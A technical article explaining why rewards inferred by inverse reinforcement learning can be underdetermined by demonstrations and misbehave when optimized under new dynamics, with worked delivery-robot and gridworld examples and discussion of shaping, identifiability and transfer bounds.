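# Errors in inferred rewards when they are optimized in new environments

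## Inferring a reward from demonstrations and reusing it elsewhere

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what an agent is trying to achieve from demonstrations, which are sequences of states and actions that an expert, often a person, produced while doing a task. The method uses these to compute a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for better actions. Ng and Russell (2000) first stated the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Engineers use IRL when a task is easy to demonstrate but hard to write down as a formula; driving is the usual example. They then pass the inferred reward to a planning or learning algorithm, which searches for behavior that maximizes it.

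The inferred reward can differ from the expert's actual reward. The difference may never show in the environment where the expert worked, because the method picked a reward under which the expert's behavior scores highest there. When an agent optimizes the same reward in another environment, the difference can lead it to act in ways that score poorly under the expert's actual reward.

### The task as a Markov decision process

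Nearly all of this work describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a start state $s_0$, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. It also has dynamics $p(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a policy is the discounted reward it collects on average,

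$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and an optimal policy is one with the highest return.

Suppose a delivery robot starts at a depot and has to reach a door. Its only choice is whether to leave the depot by a paved path, which takes two steps to cross, or by a lawn, which takes one. The owner would prefer that it keep off the lawn. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$, and the robot stays at the door once it arrives.

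| State | True reward per step | Discounted visits: expert | Discounted visits: coin-flipper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path, first stretch | −1 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Path, second stretch | −1 | 0.81 | 0.405 |
| Lawn | −5 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Door | 0 | 7.29 | 7.695 |

The path's return is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71 and the lawn's is −1 − 4.5 = −5.5, so the expert always takes the path. The coin-flipper policy picks between the two at random.

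The two right-hand columns are occupancy measures, here added up over actions. The occupancy measure of a policy is how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

Some authors multiply this by $1-\gamma$ so that it sums to one. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use $\rho_\pi$ to write the return as a weighted sum of rewards, $J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$. The table has a zero for the lawn because the expert never goes onto it, so the lawn's reward has no effect on the expert's return.

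### Two routes from the same demonstrations

Behavioral cloning fits a policy to the demonstrations by supervised learning, without inferring a reward. The states are the inputs and the expert's actions are the labels. A common version chooses the policy parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded actions most probable, maximizing $\sum \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ over the recorded pairs. This objective doesn't include the dynamics either. The delivery robot would learn only to take the path when it is at the depot. The method is simple and takes little compute. Its known weakness is that small mistakes can lead the agent into states the expert never visited, where it makes further mistakes.

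IRL fits a reward to the same data and gets its policy by planning with that reward. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) compare cloning and IRL on a robot that has to cross a city quickly and can learn only from an expert's example routes. Cloning might teach the robot to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never reached. IRL might instead infer that the expert's routes favor roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and a planner can apply that preference to streets that appear in no demonstration. However, IRL can take a lot of computation. Ho and Ermon point out that many IRL algorithms repeatedly solve a full reinforcement-learning problem in an inner loop, and that they return only a reward, from which the actions still have to be derived.

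How accurate the reward has to be depends on what it is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that when IRL is used only for imitation, the inferred preferences need not match the expert's true intentions, as long as they help with imitation. They do need to match when the purpose is to learn what somebody wants. Reuse in a new environment looks much more like this second case, since a planner there has only the reward to guide it.

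### Three models of the expert

Inferring a reward from an expert's actions requires an assumption about how the expert chooses actions given the reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, set out the three assumptions in common use. All three use the action value $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. At the depot, $Q^*$ is −2.71 for the path and −5.5 for the lawn.

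The oldest assumption is that the expert is simply optimal:

$$\pi_E \in \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

An expert of this kind never crosses the lawn. But real people make mistakes, and one mistake in the data can rule out every reward except trivial ones, such as one that is the same everywhere.

The entropy-regularized model adds a bonus for randomness, with a weight $\lambda > 0$:

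$$\pi_E = \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The solution has a tidy form. Define "soft" values by the recursion

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda},$$

and the expert's policy is $\pi_E(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda}$. Every action gets some probability, and better ones get exponentially more. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the practical reason for the bonus: it lets the algorithm treat a poor action as a random mistake, so that no set of demonstrations is impossible under the model.

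The softmax model, which comes from the Bayesian version of IRL that Ramachandran and Amir introduced, applies the same exponential rule to the ordinary action values, with a temperature $\beta > 0$:

$$\pi_E(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}.$$

The two noisy models are similar and often agree. With $\lambda = \beta = 1$, both put the robot on the lawn about 6% of the time. They differ in how they value future choices. Suppose the lawn has two equally muddy tracks across it instead of one. The softmax expert's lawn probability stays the same, because a second bad track doesn't change the best available return. The entropy-regularized expert gets a bonus for being able to randomize between the two tracks, so its lawn probability rises to about 10%. An algorithm that assumes the wrong model will infer slightly different rewards from the same behavior.

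None of the three models describes people well. Skalse and Abate point out, among other differences, that people do not discount the future exponentially, as $\gamma^t$ does, and that people are often sensitive to risk, while the standard models are risk-neutral. They also cite experiments in which a wrong model of the expert produced large errors in the inferred reward and a better model produced smaller ones. More demonstrations do not remove the errors that come from a wrong model.

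### The maximum entropy objective

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on the idea of entropy to cope with noisy, imperfect driving data, which in their case meant more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from Pittsburgh taxis. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, also handles random dynamics properly, and Gleave and Toyer call it the most popular formulation of IRL. It uses the entropy-regularized expert with $\lambda = 1$ and solves

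$$\min_r\, \max_\pi\;\; H(\pi) \;+\; \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a) \;-\; \sum_{s,a} \rho_E(s,a)\, r(s,a),$$

where $\rho_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure, estimated from the demonstrations, and $H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)]$ is the policy's causal entropy, its discounted randomness. (Ho and Ermon write the same problem in costs, with the signs reversed.)

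The inner maximization uses the soft-value recursion above to find the learner's best policy for the current reward. The outer minimization then changes the reward to shrink the learner's lead over the expert. In practice, an algorithm alternates between the two. It computes the learner's policy, rolls that policy forward to get its visits, then raises the reward wherever the expert visits more than the learner and lowers it wherever the learner visits more. It repeats this until the two sets of visits are close enough. Gleave and Toyer show that, when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, this procedure is the same as choosing the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. The maximum-likelihood version also works when the reward is a neural network.

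The table above contains the first step of this procedure for the delivery robot. The reward has one adjustable number per state, and each starts at zero. All choices are then equally good, so the learner is the coin-flipper. Subtracting its visits from the expert's gives the direction in which each number moves: +0.45 and +0.405 for the two stretches of path, −0.45 for the lawn, and −0.405 for the door. The door's number goes down, even though the expert has nothing against the door, because the shortcut gets the coin-flipper there a step early and it spends more time there than the expert does. The algorithm adjusts the numbers until the learner's visit counts match the expert's, and interpreting the numbers as what the expert wants requires a further argument.

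Ho and Ermon prove that with an unrestricted reward, no penalty on its complexity and full knowledge of the expert's policy, the learner's occupancy measure (how often it visits each state-action pair) equals the expert's exactly. With a finite dataset, an exact match would bar the learner from every state-action pair missing from the data, so practical algorithms match only approximately. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* uses a penalty that, as *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates it, amounts to minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a statistical distance, between the two occupancy measures, minus an entropy bonus. Whether the match is exact or approximate, the occupancy measures depend on the dynamics of the environment where the expert worked. Under other dynamics, the same reward leads to different visits, and the objective gives no guarantee about those.

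### What counts as a new environment

People want to reuse rewards because a reward describes the purpose of a task, which should stay the same in a new environment, while a policy only specifies what to do. Ng and Russell called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan et al., 2026) considers a reward learned from drivers on a closed test track and then used on city streets. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) considers whether one car's reward could be used to train another car in another city. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) addresses how to choose the environments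 in which to collect demonstrations, because transfer requires experts acting under sufficiently different dynamics and experts are expensive. However, Ng and Russell were describing the expert's actual reward, and their description applies to an inferred reward only to the extent that it is correct.

A new environment can differ from the original in several ways. The dynamics may change so that the same action has a different result, as when the road is icy, the load is heavier, or a robot copies a human whose body works differently. The layout may change, as when a wall is moved or a gate is opened. Formally, a moved wall is also a change in dynamics, but it tends to matter more because it can open regions the expert could not reach. The agent may also start somewhere the expert never did. Lazzati and Metelli allow all of these changes, along with a new discount factor and a limit on some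 cost, and Hao and colleagues also let the amount of randomness in the policy change.

Both of those definitions keep the set of states fixed, so they don't easily cover unseen objects or terrain. If somebody plants a flower bed between the depot and the door, a reward stored as one number per known state has no entry for it. A reward computed from features such as color, height or camera pixels will assign the flower bed some number, whether or not any demonstration provides evidence about what that number should be.

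Even a mild change in the environment can make the best policy depend on reward values that the demonstrations did not constrain. If ice covers the robot's path and each attempt to move forward along it succeeds one time in five, the path's return under the true reward becomes −6.28, against −5.5 for the lawn, so the robot should cross the lawn. A cloned policy still takes the path. Its suboptimality, the true return it loses compared with the best policy in the same environment, is 0.78. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a reward transferable when planning with it keeps this loss below a chosen tolerance under every set of dynamics of interest.

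A planner's route depends on the reward inferred for the lawn. At −5 it crosses the lawn, and at −6 it stays on the icy path. At −2 it would cross the lawn even in a light frost, when only one attempt in five fails and the owner would much rather it kept to the path. All three values are consistent with an optimal expert who was never seen on the lawn. This raises the question of what an agent does when it optimizes an inferred reward in places where nobody demonstrated anything.

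## What demonstrations leave undetermined about the reward

The delivery robot's demonstrations put an upper limit on the lawn's reward but no lower limit. If each stretch of path has a reward of −1, an optimal expert would have crossed the lawn had the lawn's reward been above −1.9. The feasible set is the set of all rewards that fit the demonstrated behavior under a given model of the expert. An IRL algorithm returns only one member of this set.

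Demonstrations can set an upper limit on the reward of a place only if the expert could have gone there. Suppose a locked gate closes off a courtyard next to the lawn. No policy could reach the courtyard, so the expert's absence from it is not evidence about its reward, and any value is consistent with the demonstrations. If somebody later opens the gate, the planner will use whichever value the algorithm happened to return.

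A noisy expert reveals more, at least in principle. Under the entropy-regularized model with $\lambda = 1$, the log-odds between two actions equal the difference in their soft values. If the expert chooses the lawn with probability 5.8%, the path's soft value must be 2.79 higher than the lawn's. But this calculation requires the exact probability, and demonstrations only give an estimate. Such an expert has about a 30% chance of never stepping on the lawn in 20 demonstrations.

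### Features that never varied

Engineers often write the reward as a weighted sum of features, $r_w(s,a) = w^\top \phi(s,a)$, so that evidence from one place applies to others that look similar. This leaves far fewer unknowns, but the demonstrations may still not determine every weight. Suppose everything green in the training yard is grass, and all the grass is green. The demonstrations then constrain only the sum of the weights on "green" and "grass", no matter how many are collected in that yard. A penalty of 4 on grass fits them as well as a penalty of 4 on green, but only the penalty on green would apply to a path painted green.

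*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that feedback from one environment can leave the reward undetermined. If a person prefers one trajectory to another, the reward weights $w$ must satisfy $w^\top \Delta\Phi \ge 0$, where $\Delta\Phi$ is the first trajectory's discounted feature totals minus the second's. A change to $w$ at right angles to every $\Delta\Phi$ the environment can produce alters no preference there, so no feedback collected in that environment can detect it. The paper proves that if a second environment adds a new direction to this set of differences, some wrong weight vector fits all possible feedback from the first environment but conflicts with feedback from the second. The theorem assumes unlimited, noise-free feedback, so the ambiguity comes from the environment rather than the sample size.

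Larian and colleagues give two small gridworlds with the same features and true weights but different layouts. Every reward that fits optimal behavior in the first also fits optimal behavior in the second, but some rewards that fit in the second do not fit in the first. The choice of which gridworld to demonstrate in therefore matters a good deal, because optimal behavior in the first rules out more rewards.

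### Potential shaping

Some ambiguity remains even when the expert has visited every state and every feature has varied. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described it. Pick any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here the reward may also depend on the next state $s'$. Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every policy's return from a given start state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change under any dynamics, provided the discount factor stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove the stronger result that this form of shaping preserves preferences between all probability distributions over trajectories from a given start state.

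The trouble starts when the reward has only $s$ and $a$ as inputs, as in most of the theory. The shaping term then has to average over next states:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The training dynamics $p$ are now baked into the reward.

The damage can occur with only two states. A robot is either in a hall or in a charging room, and it can press a green or a red button. In training, green takes it to the charging room and red takes it to the hall, wherever it was before. The true reward is 1 for each step in the charging room. The charging room has a potential of 1 and the hall has a potential of 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

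| Room | Button | Next room in training | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Green | Charging room | 0 | 0.9 |
| Hall | Red | Hall | 0 | 0 |
| Charging room | Green | Charging room | 1 | 0.9 |
| Charging room | Red | Hall | 1 | 0 |

The shaped reward is 0.9 for pressing green and 0 otherwise. With the original wiring, it ranks all policies as the true reward does. After an electrician swaps the wires, a robot starting in the hall should press red, for a true return of 9. A robot that plans with the shaped reward instead presses green forever, so it stays in the hall and earns no true reward.

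If the algorithm had stored the shaped reward with the next room as an input, the reward would have been 0.9 for arriving in the charging room, and it would still have worked after the swap. But green always led to the charging room in training, so no demonstration distinguishes a reward for pressing green from a reward for arriving in that room.

### What an exactly known policy identifies

Suppose somebody knows the expert's action probabilities exactly, in every state. For an entropy-regularized expert the feasible set then has a simple description. Rearranging the soft-value equations gives

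$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi_E(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The policy determines the first term. The value function $V$ can be anything, since action probabilities depend only on differences between actions in the same state. Every choice of $V$ gives a reward that explains the expert perfectly, and the rewards from any two choices differ by a shaping term. So the expert's policy identifies the reward up to shaping, a result that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour credit to several earlier papers, including Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Skalse and Abate prove the same for the softmax expert. We learn less from an expert who is simply optimal. $V$ can still be anything, and the reward of each unused action can also be arbitrarily low, which is why the lawn's reward could be −5 or −500.

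This ambiguity doesn't affect planning in the training environment if the noisy expert is modeled correctly, because all the feasible rewards rank policies there identically. It does matter for transfer to new dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in an earlier paper that exact transfer to a set of dynamics that contains every small variation around some member is possible if and only if the reward is known up to a constant. A constant $c$ adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to every return under any dynamics, so it doesn't change how policies rank. Shaping leaves one free number per state, and exact transfer to such a set requires reducing these to a single free constant.

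### Rewards that depend only on the state

One remedy is to forbid the reward from depending on the action. This works in the two-button example because a reward of 0.9 for pressing green cannot be written as a function of the room alone, and the restriction allows only constant shaping terms. *Learning robust rewards with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) applies this restriction to adversarial IRL. The method trains a classifier to separate the expert's transitions from the learner's, and the classifier's score contains the expression $g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$. The function $h$ is meant to absorb the shaping, and $g$ is the state-only reward kept for reuse.

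However, the restriction only helps where actions differ enough in their effects. A shaping term stays state-only whenever, in each state, all the actions lead to the same expected potential. The delivery robot has a real choice only at the depot, so this condition is easy to meet. A potential of −1.9 on both the lawn and the first stretch of path, −1 on the second stretch, −1.71 on the depot and 0 on the door turns the true reward into a state-only reward with no penalty on the path and a penalty of 3.1 on the lawn. This reward reproduces the noisy expert's 5.8% exactly. When the path ices over, the reward doesn't penalize delay there, so a planner using it stays on the ice and loses the same 0.78 that a cloned policy would.

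Demonstrations also leave a state-only reward undetermined in states the expert never visited. The identification results assume that the policy is known exactly in every state, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also assume that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency. The courtyard behind the locked gate violates both assumptions. No available action leads there, so its reward doesn't affect the action values that explain the expert's choices. Using a state-only reward reduces the number of undetermined values for the courtyard from one per action to one, but a planner can still be drawn there if that value is too high.

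### Experts in two environments

The other remedy is to watch experts who share a reward but act under different dynamics. Each expert's behavior narrows the possible rewards to the true reward plus a shaping term for that expert's environment. The inferred reward has to fit both experts, so only shaping terms common to the two environments remain possible. An expert working with the swapped wires would press red, which a reward for pressing green can't explain.

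There is an exact test for when two environments suffice. List the state-action pairs as rows. Let $E$ be the matrix that copies each state's value to all of its actions, and let $P$ be the matrix of transition probabilities, so that the shaping terms are all the vectors $(E - \gamma P)v$. With $P^0$ and $P^1$ for the two environments, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in inverse reinforcement learning*, require

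$$\operatorname{rank}\big[\,E - \gamma P^0,\;\; E - \gamma P^1\,\big] = 2|S| - 1.$$

Each block has $|S|$ independent columns. Constants are shaping terms in every environment, so the column spaces of the two blocks always share at least one direction, and the matrix has rank at most $2|S| - 1$. When the rank equals $2|S| - 1$, the column spaces share only the constants, and the reward transfers to every environment.

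### A reversed reward that passes the test

The rank condition assumes perfect knowledge of both policies, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use an example to show how little it guarantees without that knowledge. The example has states 0 and 1, actions 0 and 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The expert earns a reward of 1 for each step in state 1 and is entropy-regularized with $\lambda = 1$. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. In the second, it is 0 with probability 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises this probability by a small $\beta$.

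Now suppose the algorithm returns the true reward with its sign reversed, which gives −1 for each step in state 1. The first expert is exactly optimal under this reward, and the second is optimal up to an error proportional to $\beta$. The two environments also differ enough to satisfy the rank condition for every $\beta$ above zero. So the reversed reward is a good solution to the IRL problem by the usual standards.

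The demonstrations barely distinguish the true reward from the reversed one because actions have almost no effect in training. In the first environment the agent can't influence where it goes, so every policy visits the states equally often and the expert chooses at random whatever its reward is. In the second environment only one action in one state matters. At $\beta = 0.01$, the expert picks action 1 in state 0 about 50.2% of the time under the true reward and would pick it about 49.8% of the time under the reversed one. Separating these rates by two standard errors takes roughly 50,000 observed choices. Restricting the inferred reward to depend only on the state wouldn't have helped, because both rewards already meet that restriction.

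Under new dynamics the sign matters a great deal. Let action 0 in state 0 keep the agent there, and let action 1 move it to state 1 for good. The true reward calls for moving immediately. An agent that plans with the reversed reward stays put with probability of about 96% at each step. Starting from either state with equal probability, it loses about 4.81 in true return, counting the entropy bonus. (The paper's formula for the new dynamics has state 1 where the reported loss requires state 0; the formula as printed gives a loss of about 1.1.)

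### How different the environments have to be

At $\beta = 0$, the two training environments in the example have exactly the same shaping terms, even though the chance of state 0 is 75% in one and 25% in the other. The important difference between environments is in what the actions do, and a yes-or-no rank test can't measure how large that difference is.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how much two environments' sets of shaping terms differ using principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to subspaces of higher dimension. The first principal angle is always zero, because both sets contain the constants. The second, $\theta_2$, is the smallest angle between the sets after the constants are set aside. With finite data, each expert's demonstrations confine the reward to a band around the rewards formed by adding that environment's shaping terms to the true reward. The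 region where the two bands overlap is small if they cross at a wide angle, but long and thin if they cross at a narrow one. The reversed reward lies far out along this long, thin region.

Their theorem turns the picture into a bound. If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the inferred reward, then the loss under any dynamics whatever is at most

$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

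where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the entropy bonus, the discount factor, the range of rewards and how often policies visit each state. The constants are enormous. With two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of size up to 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the formula multiplies $\hat\varepsilon$ by more than a trillion, and it gets worse as the expert becomes less random. The authors say themselves that this is a worst-case bound with room for improvement. It is more useful as a guide to which pairs of environments to prefer than as a way of certifying a particular reward.

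Their experiment supports using the second angle in this way. It used a 6×6 grid with four actions and a wind that can push the agent one cell further. One expert worked in a north wind and the other in an east wind, with the same probability of a push, which ranged from 0.01 to 1. Each expert supplied between a thousand and a million demonstrations of 100 steps. The experiment then tested the inferred reward by planning with it in a south wind, and in still air with the four actions rotated so that "right" meant "down". Stronger wind during the demonstrations gave a larger second angle, a reward closer to the true one and better transfer to both test environments, most clearly with the rotated actions. The experiment also showed that the method needed a lot of data, even in a world with only 36 cells.

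### Why one environment gives no general guarantee

Skalse and Abate prove an impossibility result for learning a reward from a single environment. They let the reward depend on the next state, which adds a further ambiguity because the reward can then change without changing any action's expected reward in training. Such a change doesn't affect the behavior predicted by any of the three standard models of the expert. They show that, for any model with this property and any new dynamics that differ from the training dynamics in even one state, some pair of rewards explains the same expert behavior but has different optimal policies in the new environment. They also prove that the feasible set contains rewards that are as far apart as possible, on a scale where the maximum distance means that two rewards rank policies in opposite order.

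The two-button robot shows how this can happen after a tiny change. Suppose the green button in the hall now fails 1% of the time, leaving the robot where it was. It never failed in training, so the demonstrations fit any reward for pressing green in the hall and staying there. If that reward is +10,000, pressing green in the hall gains an expected 100, and the planner will keep returning to the hall to press it again, whereas if it is −10,000, the planner will never press green there. If the failure rate were a hundred times smaller, a reward a hundred times larger would have the same effect.

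This argument requires rewards of unlimited size and considers the worst reward in the feasible set. Nothing would lead an algorithm that favors small or simple rewards to assign 10,000 to an event it has never seen. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case analysis and sketch a version for true rewards drawn from a known distribution. Their result does hold, however, even when the learner has a correct model of the expert and unlimited data. They also prove a matching result for a change of discount factor, which requires only that actions affect the next state in at least one state.

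The result looks as though it contradicts a second theorem by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, which guarantees that a reward from one expert transfers approximately to nearby dynamics. Their bound on the loss is

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\max\Big\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\; D^2 \sin^2\theta_{\max}\Big\},$$

where $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments and $D$ is the greatest distance between any two rewards under consideration. The difference lies in $D$. They bound the size of the rewards and exclude the next state from the reward's inputs. As $D$ grows the bound becomes empty, which is the regime of the impossibility proof. So small changes in dynamics are fairly safe to the extent that somebody has good grounds for limiting the reward in advance, and those grounds have to come from outside the demonstrations.

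### Imperfect demonstrators and chosen environments

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes an upper limit $\varepsilon_k$ on each demonstrator's suboptimality instead of a noise model of the expert. It keeps every reward under which each demonstrator stays within its limit. Rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, which fixes the scale.

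New demonstrations can rule out a reward that fits all the earlier ones. Suppose the demonstrators so far have covered 20 state-action pairs, and consider a reward that is 1/20 on each of those pairs and zero elsewhere. All the existing demonstrators are optimal under it, since they never leave those pairs. Now add a demonstrator that spends 10% of its discounted time on other pairs. Under this reward it falls short by 0.1/20 = 0.005 per step, a tenth of the maximum. If the limit on its shortfall is tighter than that, the reward drops out of the feasible set. Kim and colleagues prove more generally that the set strictly shrinks when the new demonstrator's limit is below the share of its discounted time on uncovered pairs, divided by the number of pairs already covered. A mediocre demonstrator that visits new pairs can therefore be informative, but only if its limit is tight enough and correct,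 because a limit set too low can rule out the true reward.

They also show that combining the demonstrators' behavior can recover rewards under which the truly optimal behavior is nearly optimal, even when no single demonstrator is near-optimal. These results hold for one fixed environment. Adding shaping terms for that environment leaves the optimal behavior optimal, so even perfect recovery in this sense does not rule them out. The constant reward also remains feasible for any set of demonstrations, so the method needs a separate rule for choosing among the remaining rewards.

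Removing the shaping terms requires new environments, and Larian and colleagues tested how much choosing them carefully helps. Their algorithm first picks environments one at a time, choosing whichever adds the most new constraints on the reward weights. It then picks individual demonstrations or other feedback within those environments in the same way. They generated 50 gridworlds and 50 small mazes with lava, with one true reward per domain, and held out 10 of each for testing. Rewards learned from the selected feedback led to no loss in the unseen gridworlds and almost none in the unseen lava mazes. The same amount of feedback spread evenly at random led to clear losses in both.

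The number of environments doesn't explain the gap. With demonstrations alone, the algorithm used an average of 4.3 gridworlds and 5.5 lava mazes, while random selection used slightly more, 5.2 and 7.1. But the teacher in these experiments knew the true reward and the dynamics of every training environment, and its feedback contained no mistakes. The unseen environments also came from the same generator and used the same features, so the experiments tested only new arrangements of those features. The weight on a feature absent from every training environment would still be unconstrained.

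## How a fitted reward gets its values for unseen states

A reward stored as a formula or a neural network returns a number for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the demonstrations. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, analyzes a favorable case in which the expert is noisy in exactly the way the algorithm assumes and the true reward of one action in each state is known, which removes the shaping ambiguity. Unlimited data then identify the reward, but only for the state-action pairs that the expert's behavior covers. For every other pair, the number depends on the model's design and training procedure.

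### Equal fits with opposite values

Take the yard where all the grass is green and nothing else is. Let the delivery robot's reward be −1 per step plus $w_1 \cdot \text{green} + w_2 \cdot \text{grass}$, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not. The demonstrations fix only the sum of the weights. If that sum is −4, the lawn gets its correct reward of −5 under all of these weights:

| Weights (green, grass) | Green lawn | Path painted green | Dry brown grass |
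|---|---|---|---|
| −4, 0 | −5 | −5 | −1 |
| 0, −4 | −5 | −1 | −5 |
| −2, −2 | −5 | −3 | −3 |
| 2, −6 | −5 | +1 | −7 |
| −6, 2 | −5 | −7 | +1 |

The rewards in the last two rows fit the demonstrations equally well, but one gives a bonus for stepping on the painted path and the other gives that step the heaviest penalty in the table.

The initial weights can determine which row the algorithm returns. The two features always have the same value in training, so each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays constant. Training from (0, 0) ends at (−2, −2), while training from (4, −4) ends at (2, −6), which gives the painted path its bonus.

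A regularizer, which is a penalty on complicated or extreme weights, removes the dependence on the starting point. Among the weights that fit equally well, penalizing the sum of squares selects (−2, −2). A Bayesian prior that concentrates both weights near zero has the same effect. But the result depends on the units of the features. If the engineer records grass as a blade height of 10 centimeters instead of as 1, the same penalty assigns −3.96 of the −4 to grass and only −0.04 to green. The choice of units therefore changes the inferred reward for a path painted green from −2 to −0.04, even though engineers don't choose units for that purpose.

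A feature absent from every demonstration, like the lava that appears only in the test maps of the Lavaland experiments, keeps its initial weight or shrinks to zero. A reward of zero still ranks a state against the others. If the robot's reward has one number per state and a regularizer pulls the numbers that the demonstrations don't determine toward zero, the courtyard behind the locked gate gets a reward of 0, the same as the door.

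### How a neural network continues past the data

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) analyzes networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network computes a function made of finitely many flat pieces, so along any line out from the origin the function eventually becomes straight. The paper proves that for very wide two-layer networks this happens quickly once the line leaves the range of the training data. In its experiments, networks with different depths, widths and learning rates behaved the same way. The slope depends on the training data and the direction of the line.

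Suppose a reward network is fitted to city driving data in which the highest speed is 60 km/h, and near that speed its output rises by 0.02 per km/h. If the output keeps rising at that rate, driving at 200 km/h gets 2.8 more reward than driving at 60 km/h. The demonstrations contain no evidence that the reward should be higher by that amount, or higher at all.

Smoother units do not solve this. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a network of GELUs, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and found that its output diverged in both directions, even though a single GELU flattens out in one. Restricting the output to a fixed range limits the size of the error but does not prevent it.

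### A discriminator at its optimum

Adversarial imitation methods can produce a reward with no information about the task even where the expert did go. These methods train a discriminator $D(s,a)$ to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, while the learner tries to make them indistinguishable. *ADAIL* (2020) gives the objective as

$$\min_\pi \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))],$$

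with $-\log(1-D)$ as a common choice of reward for the learner. At any one pair, the best discriminator maximizes $\rho_E \log D + \rho_\pi \log(1-D)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

This reward is useful early in training. Against the coin-flipping robot, $D^*$ is 0.67 on the path and 0 on the lawn, so the learner receives 1.10 per step on the path and nothing on the lawn. Once the learner visits every state as often as the expert does, $D^*$ is 0.5 and the reward is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ on the path, at the depot and at the door. Fu and colleagues conclude that this discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. It measures how the expert differs from the current learner, and successful training removes that difference. A new agent trained with the final discriminator would therefore receive a constant reward.

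The value of one half holds only in states that the expert or the learner visits. Neither crosses the lawn after training, so the lawn no longer affects the objective, and the discriminator can output any value there. That value may be left over from the coin-flipping stage or be a side effect of later updates for other states.

A constant reward also changes behavior when episodes can end. At 0.69 per step and $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that never finishes collects 6.9, while one that finishes after three steps collects 1.9. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that the reward $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive, so it encourages the agent to prolong the episode regardless of how the discriminator classifies its actions. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that the reward is right when the task is to stay upright or keep moving.

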